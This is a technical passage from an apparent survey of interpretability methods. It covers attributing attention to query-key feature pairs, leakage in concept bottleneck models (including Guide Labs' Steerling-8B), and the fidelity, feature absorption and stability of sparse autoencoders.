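### Attributing attention to queries and keys

Four months later, many of the same researchers published a way to fill the gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before the softmax. With x for the residual stream at the querying token and y for the stream at the token it might attend to,

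score = xᵀ W y

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each stream as a sum of features plus a bias and an error term. If feature m has activation aₘ and direction uₘ at the first token, and feature n has activation bₙ and direction vₙ at the second, then

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (uₘᵀ W vₙ) + terms with a bias or an error

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. A drawback is the number of pairs, since 100 active features at each token make 10,000 pairs.

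Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given influence. The number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream in terms of features at every layer, so that each step crosses only one layer of attention. As a result, influences that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the explanation may hold only close to the prompt under study.

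For "Aunt Sally", the method shows that an early set of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts.

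Getting this effect required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. Freezing the attention of all the other heads reduced the number needed by more than half. Freezing attention can therefore make a few heads look more decisive than they are, because it prevents other heads from taking over.

The heads that fetch the answer to the World War II question respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing those features on B and adding them to A or C. They could not trace how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error terms hide the inputs from other tokens.

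Another example shows that guesses about the missing part can be wrong. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected it to work out a banana's colour first and then compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, others do so when they clash, and each set outputs a different verdict. The features on "banana" that feed into the verdict did not clearly explain why the answers differed, so a graph with frozen attention would have missed the step that decides between them. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed to "No".

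The method explains a token's score, but because of the softmax, the attention that token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. With two tokens to choose from, a score of 5 gets 98% of the attention if the other score is 1, and 12% if it is 7. A full explanation would therefore also have to cover the tokens that got little attention, and finding the important ones still takes manual inspection. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues look for a more compact description in their paper *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). They split the joint space of queries and keys into low-dimensional components that people can interpret, and a score is high when a query and a key line up within them.

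Sparse attention makes these attributions much easier to compute, because an edge with a closed gate contributes exactly zero. In ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, Draye and colleagues needed on average 16 times fewer query-key pairs in the sparse model than in the original to account for 90% of the influence between two features. The computation took minutes per graph instead of hours. When GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five heads carry 80% of the influence in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original.

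Draye and colleagues think this circuit agrees with one that Kamath and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku for a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", but the two agree only loosely. In Haiku, features for "opposite" act through the query, and suppressing them there makes the model offer synonyms of "petit". In the sparse GPT-2, features for "opposite" act mainly through the key, while the query depends mostly on features for words in quotation marks. The two models may solve the task differently, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the original GPT-2 works like either of them.

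## Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, people start by choosing a list of concepts, such as "red wings" and "hooked beak". The network has to predict those concepts first and then derive its answer from them. With constraints on neurons, weights or attention, by contrast, researchers have to work out afterwards what each part of the network means.

### From input to concepts to answer

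An encoder g turns the input x into concept scores ĉ = g(x), usually one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. An output layer f turns the scores into an answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). If f is linear, a reader can see how much each concept added to the answer.

Researchers often test these models on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species labelled with attributes such as wing colour. If the model gives "red wings" a low score for a bird that has them, a person can set that score to 1 and rerun the output layer. This correction, called a concept intervention, should improve the prediction if the model uses the concept as people do.

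Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. With c for the true concept labels, y for the right answer, and L_c and L_y for the errors in each:

independent: g minimizes L_c(g(x), c), and f minimizes L_y(f(c), y)

sequential: g minimizes L_c(g(x), c), and then f minimizes L_y(f(g(x)), y)

joint: g and f together minimize λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)

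In independent training, the output layer learns from the true concepts, so it can't adapt to quirks in the encoder's scores. In joint training, errors in the answer also change the encoder, and λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. With λ = 0, the encoder isn't trained to match its scores to the concepts, and the model is an ordinary network.

### When the list is incomplete

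Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. A strict bottleneck avoids losing accuracy only if the concepts include everything in the input that bears on the answer:

I(y; x | c) = 0

I stands for mutual information, so the equation means that someone who knows the concepts would learn nothing more about the answer from the input. If two bird species match on every listed concept, a strict bottleneck cannot distinguish them.

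Developers can add concepts to the list, but labelling is expensive and nobody knows beforehand which concepts a task will need. Language models can propose concepts automatically, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that the resulting models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. If the list is still incomplete, developers must either accept lower accuracy or let information from outside the list reach the output. In the paper's test on CUB with 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck identified the right species 47.6% of the time, while a model with the same concepts and 500 extra unlabelled activations reached 73.3%.

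### What a score of 0.93 can hide

Information can also get through without an extra channel, inside the concept scores themselves. This is leakage, which Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The first term is the uncertainty for someone who knows the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who also sees the model's scores. If the scores convey nothing beyond the concepts, the difference is zero.

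Suppose species A and B are equally common, both have red wings, and no other concept on the list separates them. The concepts then leave one bit of uncertainty. Now suppose the encoder gives "red wings" a score of 0.91 for every A and 0.93 for every B. To a reader, both scores mean "present". But the output layer can compute

score for B − score for A = 1000 × (ĉ − 0.92)

This is −10 for A and +10 for B, which is enough to identify the right species with a probability above 0.9999. Practically no uncertainty remains, so the leakage is one bit.

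The concept loss barely penalizes this. With the usual cross-entropy, scores of 0.91 and 0.93 raise the concept loss by an average of only 0.00006 nats compared with a score of 0.92 for both species, while the error in the answer falls by 0.69 nats. In joint training, λ would have to exceed 11,000 for the concept loss to outweigh that gain. The model's concept accuracy is also perfect on these birds, since both scores are well above 0.5.

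The problem appears when a person intervenes. If they correctly confirm that an A has red wings by setting the score to 1, the difference becomes +80 and the model misclassifies the bird as a B.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict y from the true concepts and another to predict y from both the true concepts and the model's scores, then comparing their losses. On synthetic data, the estimates mostly fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage. The method has had little testing on real data.

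Parisini and colleagues score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

One score measures how much extra information the predicted concept carries about the answer, as a share of the answer's total uncertainty. A second score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about one another.

In one test, they compared two jointly trained models with the same λ. One passed probabilities to the output layer and the other passed logits, which aren't limited to values between 0 and 1. The models answered 99.0% and 99.1% of cases correctly, and their concept accuracies were just as close. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, the model using probabilities did as well as an output layer trained on true concepts, but the model using logits fell 30 percentage points short. Unlike the accuracies,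 the leakage scores distinguished the two models.

The correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight dataset settings. The shortfall is only a rough check on leakage, because a model can respond well to interventions and still leak. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

### Adding the missing bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The objective trains each concept's value to predict that concept but doesn't penalize the value for encoding other information. Even a value that encoded the whole input would satisfy it. Other information can therefore get past the constraint, much as layer normalization let hidden features back into SoLU models.

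To prevent this, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds a penalty for information beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value toward +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, regardless of the rest of the input. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, which hides small differences. The logits for 0.91 and 0.93 are 2.31 and 2.59, so with that much noise, an output layer given one such value could distinguish A from B only about 55% of the time.

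To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes off the concept list. They then measured how much information the concept values contained about those attributes beyond what the listed concepts already provided. The table shows this extra information as a percentage of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes, for the strongest penalty they tried.

| Dataset | Omitted information, standard | Omitted information, minimal | Answer accuracy, standard | Answer accuracy, minimal |
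|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the first two datasets, the task is to name an object's shape, but the listed concepts contain little information about shape. The standard bottleneck was still almost perfectly accurate, so most of its accuracy came from leakage. The concept scores that a person would read as an explanation could not account for its answers.

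The remedy works less well on natural images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it removed very little of the omitted information and still lowered accuracy by three points. The penalty barely changed concept accuracy, which stayed within half a point of the standard model's on all three natural-image datasets. A weaker penalty on CUB gave 78.3% accuracy, slightly better than the standard bottleneck, but removed less of the omitted information.

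### Side channels

Some developers openly let information bypass the concepts. They give the output layer both the concept scores and a side channel z, a set of unlabelled numbers computed from the input. This can restore accuracy, but nothing prevents the model from encoding its whole answer in z and not using the concepts.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on this channel. They replace z with a value that doesn't depend on the input, for instance by averaging over the training data, and check whether the answer changes. With y_x for the normal answer to input x and ȳ_x for the answer without the channel,

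Sidechannel Independence Score = share of inputs for which y_x = ȳ_x

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the output layer did not need the side channel. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty on the difference between the two sets of predictions. In a linear model that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and much of the output layer's weight moved from the side channel to concepts such as grey hair.

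The trade-off is much worse when the output layer is too simple for the task. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can compute it, so a linear output layer has to rely on the side channel. Debot and Marra found that when models with simple output rules had to add two handwritten digits, they were accurate only if they depended entirely on the side channel. Those that didn't depend on it were very inaccurate. Replacing the simple rule with a neural network solves this, but then people can't see how the concepts lead to the answer.

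Like top-choice agreement, the score is unaffected by changes in probability that leave the answer the same. It also can't detect leakage inside the concept scores, which Debot and Marra assume developers have dealt with separately.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and few people will use a model that gives up 26 points of accuracy. A strict bottleneck doesn't capture everything that determines the right answer either, so in this view strict and leaky models both offer partial explanations, but the leaky ones are far more accurate.

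Leaky models can also respond well to corrections if developers train them to. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, L_int, which is the error in the answer after every listed concept is set to its true value. The model with 500 extra activations, trained this way, was more accurate than the strict bottleneck and improved more when people corrected its concepts. It predicted the concepts about equally well, with an area under the ROC curve of 93.7% against 93.9%.

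The leaky model's output layer also appeared to use the concepts in much the same way as the strict model's. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starts. Without L_int, only 2.01 were the same. So there is no reason, based on the usual metrics, to call the leaky model less interpretable. Critics seldom define interpretability measurably, so Espinosa Zarlenga considers many of their claims unfalsifiable when the concepts are incomplete.

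This is a fair objection to the claim that leakage always makes interventions fail. But the agreement on metrics may reflect weak metrics. Five large weights can belong to named concepts while 500 small ones together contribute more. Debot and Marra also note that a model can respond well to corrections while much of its evidence passes through the side channel. Anyone can test one version of the charge by checking whether the named concepts are enough to predict the model's answer. A strict bottleneck passes this test even when its answer is wrong. The leaky model's extra 26 points of accuracy must come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain.

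Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The unlabelled part must hold all the information about the answer that the concepts lack (sufficiency), and the information about each concept must sit in the part a person edits (localization). L_int directly encourages only sufficiency. Localization is supposed to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions.

Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as you like. These conditions describe where information is, but not what the output layer does when someone changes one part of its input and leaves the rest alone.

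Suppose red wings should add 4 points to a species' score. If the encoder often misses red wings on certain birds, the side channel may learn to add the 4 points for those birds. When a person then corrects the concept, the red wings add 8 points instead of 4.

L_int covers only cases where someone corrects every concept, but a person supervising a model with hundreds of concepts will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders, the error at some point was higher than with no corrections.

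They therefore added a penalty for every correction that makes the answer worse. With ℓ_S for the error after correcting the set of concepts S, and i for the next concept, it is the average of

max(0, ℓ_{S+i} − ℓ_S)

The new penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy. This share overstates the problem, because any increase in average error counts as harm, however small. The worst increase along an order averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with the new penalty. However, harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what the task required, which is the situation the defence of leakage concerns.

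### Bottlenecks on existing networks

Developers can also add a bottleneck to a finished network by reading concept scores from its internal activations and fitting a new output layer to them. In the hybrid version that Debot and Marra describe, the final score is

readable score from the concepts + correction from the side channel

A reader can see both the concept score and the correction, but only the concept score has an explanation. If the concept score for "cat" is 2 and the correction is −3, the model rejects "cat" because of the unexplained correction.

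The new output layer also means that people are studying a different model from the original. High accuracy shows that the concepts can be read from the original model's activations and are useful for the task, but the original's later layers may not use them. A bottleneck of this kind therefore needs the same tests of mechanistic faithfulness as any other surrogate.

### A language model with 133,000 concepts

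The company Guide Labs trained a concept bottleneck into a language model with eight billion parameters. In the release note, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has about 33,000 "known" concepts with labels from training, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that it learns without labels, and a residual for everything else. With h for the vector that the transformer produces, k for the part built from known concepts and u for the part built from discovered ones, the residual is

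ε = h − k − u

The output layer is linear and receives k + u + ε, so the score of every possible token splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. But they account for the whole score because ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, much like the error term of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". This description is too strong, because the residual ε also contributes to the scores.

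Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from concepts. This figure includes both known concepts, which people named in advance, and discovered ones, so the share from known concepts is smaller by an unknown amount. Researchers interpret discovered concepts only after training, by projecting each one onto the vocabulary and looking at the words that score highest, as Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains.

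The 84% also depends on how the company counts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report from June 2026, gives the formula:

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is then 10/11, or 91%, although the residual accounts for the entire net score. This case probably isn't typical, since removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Guide Labs kept the residual because the model lost too much capability when trained without one.

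The known concepts may leak too. The model detects them well, with an area under the ROC curve of 96.2%, but leaky scores like the 0.91 and 0.93 in the bird example would also do well on that measure. To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's predictions with the true concept labels during training. It phased this out by the end, so the output layer then learned from the predictions. None of the company's four interpretability metrics directly tests whether a known concept's score carries extra information.

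The constraint's effect on capability seems modest. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models had different training data and designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concepts, and concluded that the constraint has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with compute. But the concept module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% at eight billion parameters, so it is risky to extrapolate from the smaller models to the larger one.

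Guide Labs tested interventions by adding a concept's vector to the model's activations. Late in the main training run, this put the requested concept into the text more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2). But the quality of the text was much lower, at 0.97 against 1.59, and about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strong the intervention was. The researchers attributed this to the lack of such edits in training, and added a phase that rewarded the model for responding to them.

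That training can make the model easier to control without showing that it normally relies on the same concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga found something similar in an image classifier trained with L_int but no concept loss. People could improve its answers by setting chosen neurons to the true concept values, because the network had learned to respond to those edits.

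## Replacing activations with sparse features

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts before training starts, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) derives its list from the activations of an existing network. The SAE loses fidelity because its features never add up exactly to the activation they describe.

### From an activation to features and back

Researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at one point in the network, often the residual stream after a middle layer. In Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models, x has 2,304 entries. An SAE for that layer might have a dictionary of 16,384 features. Its encoder computes a score for each one:

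z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

Training sets the two matrices and the constant vectors b and c. Each row of W_enc is a pattern that the encoder compares with x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. If only features 12 and 905 are active, with scores of 3 and 0.5, then x̂ is b plus three times column 12 plus half of column 905. People label the features by looking at the text that activates them.

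Without a further rule, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and nobody could read the result. The original design therefore adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

To see how much the SAE misses, researchers replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ while the model runs, and the later layers compute from x̂. They can also add back the error term, x − x̂, which restores the original output exactly but contains everything the features left out.

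### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Suppose one feature, with a direction of length 1, fully accounts for an activation of size a. If the encoder gives it the score z, the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of size 4 gets a score of 3.5, and one of size 0.4 gets 0. Researchers want the penalty to limit how many features are active, but it also charges for their size, so it makes reconstructions too small.

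Gao and colleagues avoided this in their 2024 work on GPT-4 with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and training minimizes only the reconstruction error. Another design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it are unchanged, while the loss adds a fixed penalty for each active feature, however large its score.

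Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google's JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, were still about 10% shorter than the activations. This may be only because the SAEs miss part of each activation. A least-squares reconstruction that leaves out 20% of the squared length is about 11% shorter than the original, since √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

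### The sparsity-fidelity curve

Allowing more active features lowers the error but gives people more to interpret. On a 100-token prompt, an SAE with 21 active features per token produces 2,100 activations to interpret in a single layer, and one with 61 produces 6,100. Researchers usually had to train a separate SAE for each sparsity level. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a single SAE that matched or beat separately trained ones at every level tested, so users can choose the level after training.

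The SAE that cut GPT-4 to the equivalent of about 10% of its pretraining compute had 16 million features, and Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens in 2024. They also fitted a formula for the share of variance left unexplained, with n for the size of the dictionary and k for the number of active features:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

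With 16 million features, the formula gives about 30% for k = 32 and 23% for k = 128. The second term doesn't depend on n, so a larger dictionary can't bring these figures below about 20% and 18%, respectively. The formula holds only for small k, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

More recent SAEs seem to have smaller errors, but the headline figures can mislead. On a few tokens, often the first in a text, many language models produce enormous activations that lie mostly along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If w is its share and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

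unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

Their own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan also measured SAEs that other groups had released. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of variance that the SAEs leave unexplained in middle layers.

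| SAE and model | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 21.5 | 16.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 61.2 | 12.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 65,536 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 33.5 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 65,536 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 24.8 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 110.0 | 14.6 | 22.7 |
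| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 8B | 65,536 | 100 | 27.7 | 28.3 |

By the stricter measure, each of these SAEs leaves between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance unexplained. For Gemma 3 1B, tripling the number of active features reduced the error much more than quadrupling the dictionary size did.

The Qwen-Scope figures exclude the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations. The Qwen Team left such activations out of training, so its SAEs reconstruct them very badly. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 in a similar way and inserted them on all tokens, the loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for SAEs trained on all activations. Anyone who inserts such an SAE should keep the original activations on those tokens.

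Loss recovered makes SAEs look better than variance explained does, because it is measured against a weak baseline. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B explained 77.6% of the variance on average but recovered 98.3% of the loss.

### What the error contains

Part of the error can be predicted from the activation x, so it is not all random noise. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map B to make Bx as close as possible to the error x − x̂. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this typically predicted about half of the error, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72%.

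Features missing from the dictionary would produce this kind of error. If the SAE lacks a feature with direction u, at right angles to all the others, the error contains (u·x)u, which is a linear function of x. A larger dictionary could add the feature and remove that part of the error. But B itself explains nothing to a reader, since it is a dense matrix without labelled features.

The nonlinear error is what remains after subtracting both the reconstruction and the linear prediction. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, its size stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers it fell somewhat. Allowing more active features reduced it, which fits with the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula.

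Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear part therefore seems to contain fewer undiscovered features, but the gap is modest and comes from a single starting SAE.

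Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a search procedure that chose the active features for each activation. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Larger dictionaries also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the remaining error is concentrated in particular contexts.

### Whether the error does unusual damage

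A small error could still damage the output badly if it fell in directions that later layers depend on. Engels and colleagues recount a dispute about whether SAE errors do this. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same length, and called the errors pathological. In later experiments that Stefan Heimersheim ran with Jake Mendel and with Daniel Lee, this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations.

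The disagreement is about which random change makes a fair comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A completely random direction mostly misses the directions of high variation, while the difference between two real activations follows them. SAE errors do about as much damage as a realistic change of the same size, which is more than a change in a completely random direction would do.

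Engels and colleagues also inserted reconstructions with either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error added back. Restoring either part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. The nonlinear error that larger dictionaries leave behind therefore affects the model's predictions.

### When a better curve gives worse features

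In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, several of them based on practical tasks. One task starts with a classifier that should identify people's professions but has learned to rely on gender. Researchers set a few gender-related features to zero and check whether the classifier identifies professions more accurately. In another task, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

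With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, had the best fidelity. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on fidelity but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. The best number of active features depended on the task, and 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise.

These results come mainly from Gemma 2 2B. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on the profession task, perhaps because the model represents such concepts poorly. The practical tests cover only the few concepts researchers have labels for, and simpler methods beat SAEs on several of them. A better sparsity-fidelity curve is therefore weak evidence that an SAE is more useful, but the benchmark doesn't establish that Matryoshka SAEs are best for every purpose.

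Fidelity can be a poor guide to how useful the features are, because optimizing for sparsity favors some unhelpful ones. Every pig is a mammal, so a readable dictionary would activate both "mammal" and "pig" on text about pigs. An SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the mammal direction into "pig" and activating "mammal" only for other mammals. The reconstruction is just as good, but someone watching the "mammal" feature would miss every pig, a problem called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might work on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%.

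Larger dictionaries also cause feature splitting, in which one broad feature from a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones. Splitting can help someone who wants detail, but it makes a broad concept harder to find or remove. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries improved fidelity and made individual features easier to describe, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

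Matryoshka SAEs counter this by nesting dictionaries. The first few features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. The early features have to stay broad because they can't rely on the later ones. Google used a version of this method for Gemma Scope 2, but McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question whether it resolves feature splitting.

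### What the remedies cost

Researchers can train an SAE on the model's outputs as well as its activations. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their SAEs in a short final phase, minimizing

(MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The factor α puts the two on the same scale, so β = 1 gives them equal weight. The KL term directs the SAE toward reducing errors that affect predictions. It takes more compute because each training step runs through the rest of the model. It also rewards any change to the reconstruction that brings the predictions closer to the original ones, even a change that makes up for a missing feature without representing it.

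Another remedy is to train SAEs on text from a narrow domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained this way explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every sparsity level, with higher loss recovered. With fewer subjects to cover, the same number of features can represent each one in more detail. But such an SAE may lack features for anything outside the domain, which is a serious gap if people want to understand the model's unexpected behaviour.

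Larger dictionaries need more training data, and many of their features may never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could be inactive without countermeasures, compared with only 7% in their GPT-4 SAE, which was trained with countermeasures. They also found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

More data can make the features worse even as fidelity improves. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training on 500 million tokens instead of 5 million raised loss recovered from 0.995 to 0.997, but it also raised the absorption rate from about 10% to 21%. Those SAEs had over 1,700 active features per token, far more than people normally use. Absorption can be reduced without lowering fidelity, however. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty against splitting and absorption, and it preserved the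 fidelity of the SAE designs its developers applied it to.

Google's interpretability team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The team still recommends SAEs for finding features connected to a behaviour, and suggests about 262,000 features with 30 to 60 active for most users.

### Describing a representation rather than a computation

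An SAE may be less likely to mislead than a surrogate that imitates a computation, because it only describes what an activation contains. The original weights still do all the computing before and after that point. Olah's toy surrogate replaced a general calculation with a memorized answer, but an SAE can't introduce that error because it doesn't represent how the model gets from one layer to the next.

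An incomplete description can still be useful. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team found a strongly active feature for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. The SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly, but the researchers only needed one direction that affected the behaviour.

But a description can also be wrong. People often use SAE features to explain computations by tracing how one feature affects another, and absorption would put false exceptions into those explanations. Korznikov and colleagues also got high interpretability scores from nearly random SAEs, which shows that features can be readable even if the model doesn't use them.

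The features also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, in which only 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained SAEs for Llama-3-8B on the same data. In five models, Delisle and Tan found that the features that mattered most to the model tended to be less stable than others. They ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. On average, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

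The dominant direction causes most of this. Suppose an activation is 10 units long in the direction p. One feature pointing along p can rebuild it with a score of 10. Two features tilted 60 degrees to either side of p, each with a score of 10, can also rebuild it, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK allows both solutions, and each run produces a different set of tilted features. Removing one of the pair leaves 5 units along p and almost 9 units in an unrelated direction, which can disrupt the model and make the feature look important. In four models, removing only a feature's sideways part caused 88–100% of the rise in loss that came from removing the whole feature.

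An L1 penalty discourages this, since the tilted pair's scores add up to 20 instead of 10. Researchers dropped the penalty because it shrinks activations, but when Delisle and Tan added it to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and error changed by less than 1%.

Another solution is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring top features to between 73% and 99.5%. It also reduced the damage from inserting the SAE by up to 44%. Editing the top features became somewhat more effective. In a test that edited five features to change whether a model wrote "is" or "are", success rose from 0% to 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B, but only to 7.1% on GPT-2 and 2.0% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

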